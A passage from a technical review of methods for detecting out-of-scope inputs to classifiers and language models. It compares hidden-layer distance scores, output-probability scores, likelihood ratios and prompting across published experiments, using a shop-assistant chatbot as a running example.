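With this form, we can keep some directions and drop the rest. Kamoi and Kobayashi sorted the 512 directions of the final features by variance and compared the top nine, which held about 70% of the variance, with the other 503.

| Directions used | Accuracy on the ten classes | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
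|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The directions that are nearly useless for classification detect house numbers as well as the full set does. Euclidean distance, which gives little weight to low-variance directions, reached an AUROC of 0.893. The AUROC figures measure distance from the nearest class mean, whereas the accuracy figures use directions computed without subtracting class means. With a single overall mean, directions 10 to 512 still reach an AUROC of 0.939.

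In this network, then, the final features still contained the evidence after training on labels, but mostly where a classifier makes little use of it. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore expected combining Mahalanobis distance with an output-based score to help. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, again with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the output-based score reached 0.938, a Mahalanobis detector that ignored class labels 0.974, and the two together 0.990. These detectors combined several layers and used some out-of-distribution images for fitting.

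### Fine-tuning helps with near inputs and hurts with far ones

For text, *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared the last hidden layer of RoBERTa-base before and after fine-tuning, using the state of the start-of-text token and two distance scores. The table gives AUROC for the frozen model and for a copy trained on class labels for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

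| In-scope and out-of-scope texts | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours, frozen | Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, RTE sentence pairs | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Newsgroup posts, CLINC150 queries | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| IMDB film reviews, SST-2 film reviews | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| News categories, other news categories | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

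In the first two rows, fine-tuning worsens a detector that was perfect to three decimal places. In the third, the drop may be welcome, since a sentiment classifier can handle both sets of film reviews. Fine-tuning raises both scores in the last row, which is the closest test because all the articles come from one news dataset and only the categories differ.

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the hidden states cluster. In the frozen model, the newsgroup posts formed one tight group. The class centres were on average 1.5 degrees apart, and posts lay about 4.3 degrees from their own class centre. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class centres were 91 degrees apart, and posts lay about 20 degrees from their own. Out-of-scope texts then tended to land in the gaps between classes, closer to some in-scope class than they had been to the single group. With news categories, the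 frozen model mixed in-scope and out-of-scope articles together, and fine-tuning it to separate the in-scope categories also moved the out-of-scope articles away from them.

Both effects could occur in the shop assistant. Training it to distinguish intents might make ibuprofen questions harder to detect and requests to redirect a parcel easier to detect. This also fits Podolskiy and colleagues' strong results with fine-tuned intent classifiers.

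Uppaal and colleagues found that the damage to far detection grew with training. In one variant, where the model continued its original training on the newsgroup posts before learning their labels, the detection score for Mahalanobis distance on sentence pairs fell from 0.955 after one epoch of fine-tuning to 0.919 after ten. They therefore recommend stopping early. In experiments by Colombo and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa was the one exception to this decline.

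These comparisons change the weights but keep the layer fixed. They show that training on labels can make the last layer worse at separating in-scope from out-of-scope inputs, but they don't show whether an earlier layer of the same fine-tuned model still separates them well.

### The tunnel effect in image classifiers

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) tracked this compression through the layers of image networks. They trained a plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes. At every layer they fitted a linear probe for the training classes. They found that nearly all the separation between classes happens in the early layers, and they call the remaining layers "the tunnel". The table gives the layer at which the probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

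| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | 4 | – | – |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

They also measured each layer's numerical rank, the number of singular values of the covariance matrix larger than a thousandth of the largest. Within the tunnel, the rank of the MLP and VGG-19 layers fell to about the number of classes, which is ten for CIFAR-10. The ResNet kept a higher rank, with a spike at layer 29. In VGG-19, the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps. Each class contracted towards its centre while the centres moved apart.

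Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes to their layers to test how well each layer separated ten new classes, taken from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank. Training on fewer classes lengthened the tunnel and lowered the final accuracy on new classes.

Even when the numerical rank is low, hidden states can vary in the directions it leaves out. A direction with a two-thousandth of the largest variance doesn't count towards the rank, yet exact Mahalanobis distance gives a deviation of one standard deviation there as much weight as one standard deviation along the direction of largest variance. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments, images of house numbers stood out mainly in directions of low variance.

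The tunnel also depends heavily on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes to measure how much of the best layer's accuracy on new datasets remained at the last hidden layer. The tunnel was strong in 39 networks (less than 80% retained), medium in 13, weak in 8 and practically absent in 4.

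More classes, higher image resolution and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) all weakened the tunnel. Augmentation alone raised the share retained from 64% to 78% on average. Greater depth strengthened the tunnel, with 89% retained in an 11-layer VGG network and 69% in a 17-layer one. Of eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, most had no tunnel and the two ResNet-50 models had weak ones. Harun and colleagues therefore proposed a revised hypothesis, in which the tunnel starts later as the training data become more diverse and disappears with enough diversity.

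The two studies also differ on how much harm the tunnel does. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five, and afterwards fitted a new output layer for the first five. Accuracy on those classes was 74% when they attached the layer before the tunnel and 56% when they kept the tunnel from the first task. Harun and colleagues ran a similar test with a ResNet-18 on a hundred ImageNet classes and found the reverse, with 46% accuracy before the tunnel and 51% after it.

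Both studies test whether a probe can tell new image classes from one another, not whether it can detect that an input belongs to none of the old classes. Neither study used text. By analogy, a classifier fine-tuned on two sentiment labels would probably have a strong tunnel, and a model trained on varied web text a weak one, but these experiments can't confirm that.

The final layer did better in a direct test of detection in vision models. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) applied confidence scores to every layer of seven families of pretrained vision models, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. The final layer was the best single layer in most of them. However, they scored earlier layers with the model's final output head or projection, which was trained for the final layer. Low scores at earlier layers may therefore mean only that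 this head works badly on them. Most of the studies that favour middle layers fit a new probe or distance score at each layer, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

### Generative models and the next token

A generative model learns to predict the next token, which gives its last layer a different kind of specialisation. The attention block in layer $\ell$ uses states from layer $\ell-1$, and no layer follows layer $L$, so the model uses $h_t^{L}$ only to predict the token after position $t$, and training rewards it only for that. Later layers at the same position build on a middle-layer state, and attention blocks at later positions take information from it, so training rewards that state for helping to predict many later tokens.

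Suppose the shop assistant would begin its replies to the parcel question and the request to redirect the parcel with the same word, "I". The last states of the two requests then have to produce similar predictions for that word, even if the rest of the replies would differ completely. The last states may still reflect the difference in intent, but training does little to make that difference large.

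If this is right, the wording of the prompt should affect how well last-layer detectors work. A template that makes the next token depend on the topic or intent should lead the model to keep that information in the last state. Liu and colleagues ended each prompt with a cue for the model's output and got strong last-layer results, which fits this idea but doesn't test it.

Next-token training is less likely than label training to compress the last hidden state. The classifier's gradient formula also applies to the unembedding, but with tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of ten intents. Because there are more tokens than hidden dimensions, the training signal can reach every direction of the last state.

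Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence that middle layers suit other tasks better in *Layer by Layer*. They tested every layer of several models on 32 text-embedding tasks, including classification and clustering. The models included the generative transformers Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the pretraining objective.

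They also measured how widely the states spread over different directions. Take a matrix $Z$ with one vector per row, compute the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, and divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The matrix-based entropy they mostly use is

$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

and $\exp(S_1)$ acts as an effective number of directions. It equals 10 if ten directions have equal shares and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates.

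In generative models, entropy dipped in the middle of the network, which Skean and colleagues call a "compression valley". The dip was milder in BERT. The best layers were in the same part of the network as the compressed ones. This is almost the reverse of the tunnel effect, where the compressed layers come last and work worst on new classes. Compression therefore isn't a sign of damage in itself, since much depends on which differences between inputs remain. The rise in entropy after the valley also can't add information about the request, because of the data-processing inequality.

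Skean and colleagues tested embeddings rather than scope detection, and layer comparisons on tasks closer to scope detection found much smaller differences. In the tool-use study, for example, the middle and last layers performed almost equally well. The last layers specialise in predicting the next token, which is a good reason to expect the scope signal to be harder to read there, but not necessarily much harder.

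### What the final normalisation removes

The normalisation before the unembedding discards the length of the last state. In Llama models, it divides the vector by its root-mean-square value and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}.$$

With all gains equal to 1, normalization turns both $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ into about $(0.85, 1.13)$. If out-of-scope requests tended to produce longer vectors in the same directions, this step would permanently erase that difference, except for a trace left by the tiny constant that real models add under the root. The only information lost is the vector's length, which is one number out of thousands.

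Normalisation can remove evidence in a vector's length that Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance would otherwise use. Cosine similarity ignores length, but normalisation can still change its results, because gains that differ across dimensions change the angles between vectors. Some software returns the last hidden state after normalisation and all the earlier ones before it, so a curve of AUROC by layer may drop at its final point partly because that point uses a different kind of vector.

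Normalising a hidden state can also make it easier to read. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to vision and language models, using the residual stream and the outputs of the components inside each layer. For language models, a good fixed choice was the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward block at about 60% of the depth. On average, it achieved 86% of the gain over the final-layer residual stream that was available from the best combination of layer and component.

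For each token, that normalised vector can't contain more information than the state it came from, so its advantage must come from the form of the information, the depth, or how the researchers averaged over tokens. Normalising first gives every token a similar weight in the average, whereas a few very long vectors can dominate an average of the raw residual stream. Odonnat and colleagues found larger gains from choosing the layer and component together than from choosing only the layer of the residual stream. Part of the apparent effect of depth may therefore come from where inside a layer the detector takes its vector.

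### What rescaling can explain

The simplest way to hide a signal is to shrink the directions that carry it and stretch the others. Whether this harms a detector depends on the score. Suppose a later layer turned every vector $z$ into $z' = Az+b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The mean becomes $\mu' = A\mu+b$ and the covariance becomes $\Sigma' = A\Sigma A^\top$, so

$$(z'-\mu')^\top\Sigma'^{-1}(z'-\mu') = (z-\mu)^\top A^\top\big(A^{-\top}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}\big)A(z-\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

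Exact Mahalanobis distance doesn't change. This also holds for a mean and covariance estimated from examples, because these estimates transform in the same way, provided that the estimated covariance has an inverse.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows the effect on other scores. In-scope states had mean $(0,0)$ and standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, and the point $(0,2)$ was unusual. Shrinking the second axis to a tenth of its size moves the point to $(0,0.2)$.

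| Distance of the unusual point from the in-scope mean | Before shrinking the axis | After |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis, exact | 4 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis, covariance shrunk with $\gamma = 0.1$ | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Regularisation brings back the dependence on scale because it adds the same amount of variance to every direction, which far exceeds the original variance in the small ones. Cosine similarity also depends on scale. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Dividing the second coordinate by 10 gives $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$, whose similarity is 0.98.

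Among the supervised scores, the mean-difference direction is also sensitive to scale, while Fisher's discriminant with an exact covariance is not. An unpenalized logistic probe can compensate for an invertible linear map by changing its weights, but the usual penalty discourages some of the weights this requires.

If Mahalanobis distance separates in-scope from out-of-scope inputs less well at a later layer than at an earlier one, rescaling alone can't be the reason unless the calculation departs from the exact formula, as it does when the operator regularises the covariance, when there are too few examples to invert it, or when rounding errors matter. Otherwise, the layers in between must have changed the states in a way that no invertible linear map can reproduce. They may have hidden the signal by bending the in-scope states into a shape that an ellipsoid fits badly, or lost it by merging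 states that used to be distinct. If the detector reads only one token's state, the evidence may also remain in the states of other tokens.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a CLINC150 domain has too few queries to invert the covariance matrix, so any workaround depends on the scale of the vectors. Mahalanobis distance appeared to do 0.13 better on travel queries at the selected layer than at the last one, but part of that gain could come from rescaling. Zhan and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance got worse towards the end of a sentiment classifier with 1,024-dimensional vectors and several thousand training texts. That is enough texts to invert the covariance matrix, so a non-linear change is the more likely explanation, although directions of very low variance could still have caused numerical problems.

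Mahalanobis distance can fail even when the layer still contains the signal. Using the frozen model on news articles, Uppaal and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.550 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.816 with nearest neighbours from the same hidden states.

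## What output probabilities show and what they miss

A detector can also summarise the evidence badly one step later, after the model has turned its last hidden state into logits. The two standard output-based scores each reduce the logits to a single number. Write $z_c$ for the logit of option $c$ and $p_c$ for its probability, and choose the signs so that a higher score means more likely out of scope:

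$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), which earlier sections called softmax confidence, measures how clearly the leading option beats the others. Energy mostly measures how high the leading logit is, because

$$\log\sum_c e^{z_c} = \max_c z_c - \log\max_c p_c,$$

and the last term is close to zero when the model is confident. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy score by 5. A classifier's usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly reward the network for giving in-scope inputs higher logits overall.

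In an intent classifier, MSP depends on how much better a request fits one supported intent than the others. Suppose the shop's classifier handles only tracking, refunds and cancellations, and a customer asks, "Can you track down a good dentist?" The word "track" fits the tracking intent much better than the other two, so the classifier may well assign that intent a high probability. MSP works best on out-of-scope requests that resemble several intents about equally, or none of them.

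### A classifier with three outputs

Suppose a classifier has three-dimensional hidden states and an output layer with weight rows $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0)$. In-scope states cluster around $(4,0,0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first two axes and 0.5 along the third.

| State | Logits | Largest probability | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance from the in-scope mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
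| (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, −4) | 0.98 | −4.02 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 7) | (4, 0, −4) | 0.98 | −4.02 | 14 |
| (8, 0, 0) | (8, 0, −8) | 0.9997 | −8.00 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | −1.10 | 4 |

Both output scores flag $(0,0,0)$, where the classifier gives every class the same probability. They give $(4,0,7)$ the same values as the in-scope mean, $(4,0,0)$, because every row of the classifier's weight matrix has a zero in the third position. They also score $(8,0,0)$ as more typical than the mean, because doubling a state doubles its logits here and widens the gap between the leading class and the rest. The final normalisation in Llama models would give $(4,0,0)$ and $(8,0,0)$ the same logits, so their output scores would also be the same.

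The energy score could change with the third coordinate if every row had the same non-zero entry there. If that entry were 1, the state $(4,0,7)$ would score −11.02 and look very much in scope; if it were −1, the state would score 2.98 and look out of scope. The probabilities would be the same either way, so training on labels would not favor the entry that helps detection.

### Directions that the output layer ignores

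Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this loss in *ViM*, using image classifiers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. One classifier, BiT, has 2,048 features before the output layer, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on its logits. An earlier score, based only on the angle between a feature vector and the directions that the output layer uses, detected out-of-scope photographs of textures with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.798 for MSP and 0.811 for energy.

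Their own method, virtual-logit matching (ViM), adds the missing information back to the energy score. It finds the main directions of variation in the in-scope features and measures the length of the residual $r(x)$, the part of a new feature vector outside those directions. The score ranks inputs in the same order as

$$\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert - \log\sum_c e^{z_c},$$

where $\alpha$ scales the average in-scope residual to match the average largest logit. In the three-output example, with the first two axes as the main directions, $\alpha$ is about 10. A typical in-scope state then scores about 0 and $(4,0,7)$ scores about 66. The point $(8,0,0)$ scores −8 and still gets through, because it has no residual.

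The table shows average AUROC over four sets of out-of-distribution images. KL matching, an output-based score, compares all thousand probabilities with the average pattern for each class and uses the closest match.

| Model | Features | MSP | Energy | KL matching | Mahalanobis, last features | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 2,048 | 0.773 | 0.785 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.909 |
| ViT | 768 | 0.894 | 0.949 | 0.909 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
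| DeiT | 768 | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.853 |

ViT and DeiT have fewer features than outputs, so their output layers don't have to discard any direction in feature space. On DeiT, energy still scores 0.12 below Mahalanobis distance, while KL matching, which uses the same outputs, comes within 0.02 of it. This suggests that the problem on DeiT is how energy reduces the outputs to one number.

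Output scores can also perform best. On photographs of plant and animal species, with BiT as the model, KL matching reached 0.930, compared with 0.893 for ViM and 0.857 for Mahalanobis distance. Wang and colleagues note that these images had the smallest residuals of the four sets, and that telling them apart depends on fine differences between classes, which the residual ignores.

### From three outputs to a vocabulary

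A language model is more like DeiT than BiT in this respect. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 possible tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If $\tilde h$ is the last state after normalisation, the logits are $z = W_U\tilde h$, which gives 32,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. As long as the columns of $W_U$ are linearly independent, the state can be recovered exactly:

$$\tilde h = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1}W_U^\top z.$$

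The full list of probabilities is nearly as informative as the logits. The log probabilities equal the logits minus a shared constant, so they also determine the normalised state $\tilde h$ unless moving it in some direction raises every logit by the same amount. A weighted sum of logits can therefore give the same results as a linear probe on $\tilde h$.

In practice, rounding may hide directions that barely affect the logits, and an operator can't do the calculation if the model provider returns only the few most likely tokens. Otherwise, most of the information loss comes from reducing the logits to one number.

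### Confidence about the next word

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the output layer of a language model as a linear classifier whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. This makes MSP and energy easy to compute, but the classes are unrelated to the service. High confidence means that one next token is much more likely than the others.

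Suppose a customer asks the shop assistant for the capital of France. The model may give "Paris" a probability close to 1 as the first word of its reply. A reply to "Where is the parcel I ordered on Monday?" could begin with "Your", "I", "Let" or "Could", and if these were equally likely, the largest probability would be at most 0.25. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) rejects inputs whose largest probability is low, so it would reject the parcel question before the out-of-scope question about France.

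Without a template marking where the reply starts, confidence also depends on what kind of document the model predicts. A system prompt describing the service could make the first word of the reply depend on scope, for example by making "Sorry" likely for unsupported requests. The probability of "Sorry" would then be informative, but MSP would give the same score whether the top prediction was "Sorry" or "Your", if the probability was the same. Since softmax confidence has so little connection to scope, it isn't surprising that its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.91 in Li and colleagues' comparison.

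A large vocabulary may also add noise, because most tokens are irrelevant at any given point. Liu and colleagues tested this with a score that detects wrong answers by measuring how far the last state is from the boundaries where other tokens would become the most likely. On commonsense questions answered by Llama 3.2 3B, the score had an AUROC of 0.68 when averaged over the whole vocabulary and 0.69 when averaged over 1,000 likely alternatives. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.63. Irrelevant tokens therefore lowered the score's AUROC very little, though they might affect a score for scope differently.

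### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Output probabilities become much more useful when a detector compares two models. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned a copy of a language model on in-scope text, without any intent labels, and then computed the probability of each new text under both models. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

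$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_t \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{ft}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma motivates the ratio. If the true distributions of in-scope and out-of-scope inputs were known, thresholding $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ would catch the most out-of-scope inputs for any given rate of false rejections. The fine-tuned model estimates $p_{\text{in}}$. Because $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, the ratio uses the base model's probability instead, which assumes that out-of-scope inputs look like ordinary text.

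Dividing by the base model's probability cancels much of what makes a text improbable for reasons unrelated to scope, such as length or rare words. Suppose the two models gave these log-probabilities:

| Request | Fine-tuned | Base | $S_{\text{LR}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is parcel 7F3K9Q2X?" | −40 | −52 | −12 |
| "How much ibuprofen can I give a six-year-old?" | −33 | −30 | 3 |

On its own, the fine-tuned model assigns the parcel question a lower probability because the tracking code is unpredictable. The base model can't predict the code either, so the code has little effect on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The ratio mostly measures how much fine-tuning improved prediction of the rest of the request.

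Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on three sets of requests to digital assistants. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B. The last column gives results from their own run of Podolskiy and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis, with intent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

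The ratio beats the hidden-state detector on SNIPS and nearly matches it on ROSTD. It does much worse on CLINC150, where its FPR@95 is 38%, compared with 9% for Mahalanobis distance. The researchers suggest that labels help more there because CLINC150 has 150 intents, while their version of SNIPS has five in-scope intents. An earlier study with GPT-2 had found the ratio inferior to another method that needs no labels, but with the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio beat that method on all three datasets. On Gemma 2, the ratio also beat a detector built from hidden features on most datasets.

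So output probabilities can reveal scope. MSP on a frozen model uses one number from one position, while the ratio uses the probability of every token in the request and a model trained on the service's own data. The ratio requires that training and a second forward pass. In most of their tests, the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, so an operator could store one copy of the base model and switch the added weights on and off.

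With newsgroup posts in scope and film reviews out of scope, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 and likelihood alone had 0.008. An AUROC of 0.008 means that the film reviews nearly always looked more in scope than the newsgroup posts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since every extra token lowers a text's probability and newsgroup posts are much longer. Reversing the likelihood score would give an AUROC of 0.992, so text length may be almost enough to separate the two sets.

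The ratio can also work better on longer texts. If fine-tuning makes each token of a newsgroup post slightly more probable, these differences add up, giving a 300-token post a far more negative score than a ten-word review could get. The perfect result is therefore weaker evidence than the results on short requests.

### Where the likelihood ratio fails

The ratio does worse when out-of-scope inputs don't resemble ordinary text. In a spam detection test that used only legitimate text messages for fine-tuning, likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.960 and the ratio had 0.866. Text-message spam often contains deliberate misspellings to evade filters. Both models assign these low probabilities, so dividing one by the other cancels useful evidence. On the Enron emails, the ratio did better, with 0.991 against 0.721 for likelihood alone. When the researchers fine-tuned the second model on spam instead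 of using the base model, the ratio reached 1.000 on text messages, but this approach requires examples of the spam it has to detect.

Specialised chat models are a harder case. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect general reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD 2.0 with three Llama 2 models that others had fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. They computed the ratio for the question, for the fine-tuned model's answer, and for that answer given the question. The table shows AUROC, with each model's best result in bold.

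| Fine-tuned model | Question | Answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH problems in scope) | 0.21 | 0.64 | **0.74** |
| Law | 0.25 | **0.91** | 0.39 |
| Medicine | **0.90** | 0.79 | 0.58 |

They say the results for questions are poor because questions are short and carry little information. But short questions alone would push AUROC towards 0.5, and values near 0.2 mean that the score is consistently the wrong way round. This may be because developers often train chat models to predict only the answers, so fine-tuning need not make in-scope questions more probable.

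The researchers also conclude that the ratio for the answer is consistently the best, but it is best for only one of these three models. An operator would need out-of-scope examples to choose between the versions, just as someone using hidden states may need them to choose a layer. The model also has to generate an answer before it can be scored.

### Asking the model directly

Another way to use a model's output is to ask the model whether a question is in scope. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a classifier on the last hidden layer, counting a question as in scope if an accompanying news article answers it. The task is like that of a shop assistant that must notice that the returns policy it retrieved doesn't cover gift cards.

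They built the questions from 2,000 news articles.

1. A language model listed the main claims in each article.
2. They deleted some of the claims from the list and asked the model to guess what was missing, without showing it the article.
3. They kept the guesses that the article didn't support and had the model turn each one into a question.
4. The model removed any question that the article could answer after all.

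This produced questions close to the article's subject. Given an out-of-scope question, the best search method ranked the original article first among all 2,000 articles 56% of the time.

The classifier is a small two-layer network that reads the last-layer state of a reserved token, which has no learned meaning and is added to the end of the input. It was trained on roughly 15,000 automatically labelled questions and tested on 216 questions that people had checked. It was more accurate than direct prompting for all three models tested, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the 3B model, it did about as well as prompting Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o-mini.

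Peng and colleagues infer that the hidden states contain information that a model may fail to use when asked directly. The comparison supports this, but it favors the classifier, which learned from thousands of labels, while the prompt contained no examples. The prompt also covered only whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities absent from the article, not whether the article answers it. "Does the returns policy cover gift cards bought in March?" might mention only things that the policy discusses and still have no answer there.

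The classifier may also have picked up differences in style, because separate prompts produced the in-scope and out-of-scope questions. Obvious stylistic differences probably aren't enough to explain its success, since a classifier on GPT-2's states did no better than chance. The experiment used only the last layer, so it supports last-layer detectors but doesn't show whether an earlier layer would do better.

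A separate test measured how often the models' replies to out-of-scope questions pointed out that the article had no answer. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | Basic prompt | Two examples added | Told to reason and to state if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |

The wording of the prompt changes the result by as much as 48 percentage points, so results from a single prompt don't reliably show what prompting can do. The researchers credit the 70B model's gain in the last column to reasoning, but the prompt used there also explicitly permits the model not to answer. Because the table covers only out-of-scope questions, a model that refused everything would score 100%.

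### Different questions with similar answers

Output-based scores also have a problem when very different requests lead to the same short answer. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of $1+3$ and $\int_1^3 x\,dx$, which both equal 4. They call this "pattern collapse". They found only 107 different tokens in 5,234 tokens of answers to algebra problems, compared with 1,832 in 5,000 tokens of translated text. A shop's chatbot that replies only "yes" or "no" would have the same problem, since "Can I return these shoes?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with coffee?" could get the same answer.

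They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on simple arithmetic word problems and tested it on two groups of out-of-scope problems. The far group came from areas such as geometry and precalculus, and the near group consisted of other sets of word problems. Their own detector averages the hidden states of the answer tokens at each layer, computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $f_\ell$ from the in-scope answers, and measures how much this distance changes from layer to layer:

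$$S(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lvert f_\ell - f_{\ell-1}\rvert.$$

| Score | Far, AUROC | Near, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.787 | 0.601 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.856 | 0.594 |
| Mahalanobis distance, answer states | 0.749 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance, question states | 0.759 | 0.603 |
| Change in distance across layers | 0.988 | 0.926 |

Both output-based scores do poorly on the near problems, and so does Mahalanobis distance on the answer's hidden states. Pattern collapse therefore affects any detector that uses only the end result, whether as probabilities or vectors. But it can't fully explain these failures, because distances between the questions do hardly any better. Wang and colleagues suggest that text embeddings capture mathematical content badly. In a separate embedding model, "2+3+4=?" was closer to a product of powers of $x$ and $y$ than to "8-0+9=?", probably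 because it shares more symbols with the product.

The theoretical argument for the layer-to-layer score is weak. It depends on the states at different layers being independent, although each layer adds to the state before it. It also compares the probabilities that two inputs differ at all in their changes across layers. For continuous quantities, that probability is normally 1, with or without pattern collapse.

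The measured gain is large but may be fragile. When the researchers smoothed the changes across layers and kept the best of five settings, AUROC on the near problems fell from 0.926 to 0.570 for Llama 2, but only from 0.949 to 0.942 for GPT-2 XL. They also had only 360 training problems, so all three distance-based scores may depend on how they handled a covariance matrix that has no inverse. The successful detector uses every layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether Mahalanobis distance at a single earlier layer would have been enough.

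## The shapes different boundaries take in hidden space

Even at a layer that contains the evidence, a detector fails if its score measures the wrong kind of difference. Out-of-scope states may all lie to one side of the in-scope states, scatter outside the in-scope ellipsoid in many directions, lie off the low-dimensional surface that in-scope states lie near, or sit among the in-scope states, where a distance score helps little. Li and colleagues explored these possibilities by keeping the selected layer fixed and changing only the score.

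### Six conditions at a fixed layer

Each of their six conditions has a development source and a separate set of test inputs. The development source supplies out-of-scope examples for fitting the probe and choosing the layer.

| Condition | In-scope inputs | Development source | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, far | SST-2 film reviews | RTE sentence pairs | WMT14 German–English translation data |
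| P2, cross-task | 20 Newsgroups posts | TREC questions | MNLI sentence pairs |
| P3, domain | CLINC150 travel queries | a "near split" of CLINC150 | CLINC150 banking queries |
| P4, fine intent | 38 Banking77 intents | unsupported Banking77 queries | the other 39 Banking77 intents |
| P5, paraphrase | the same 38 intents | 20 Newsgroups posts | 500 paraphrases of Banking77 queries |
| P6, null | SST-2 film reviews | RTE sentence pairs | other SST-2 film reviews |

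Qwen2.5-14B generated the P5 paraphrases, which keep the intent of the original query, so a good detector should accept them. P6 is a control in which nothing distinguishes the test inputs from the in-scope ones.

The next table gives the AUROC of four scores and the share of test inputs each score rejected at its threshold for a 5% budget.

| Condition | Logistic probe | Mahalanobis distance | PCA error | Nearest neighbours |
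|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, far | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.99 (98%) |
| P2, cross-task | 0.75 (40%) | 0.84 (0%) | 0.81 (0%) | 0.80 (0%) |
| P3, domain | 0.98 (94%) | 0.99 (92%) | 0.99 (89%) | 0.94 (67%) |
| P4, fine intent | 0.45 (4%) | 0.70 (18%) | 0.62 (12%) | 0.60 (9%) |
| P5, paraphrase | 0.60 (13%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.98 (89%) | 0.95 (73%) |
| P6, null | 0.50 (6%) | 0.50 (5%) | 0.50 (5%) | 0.50 (5%) |

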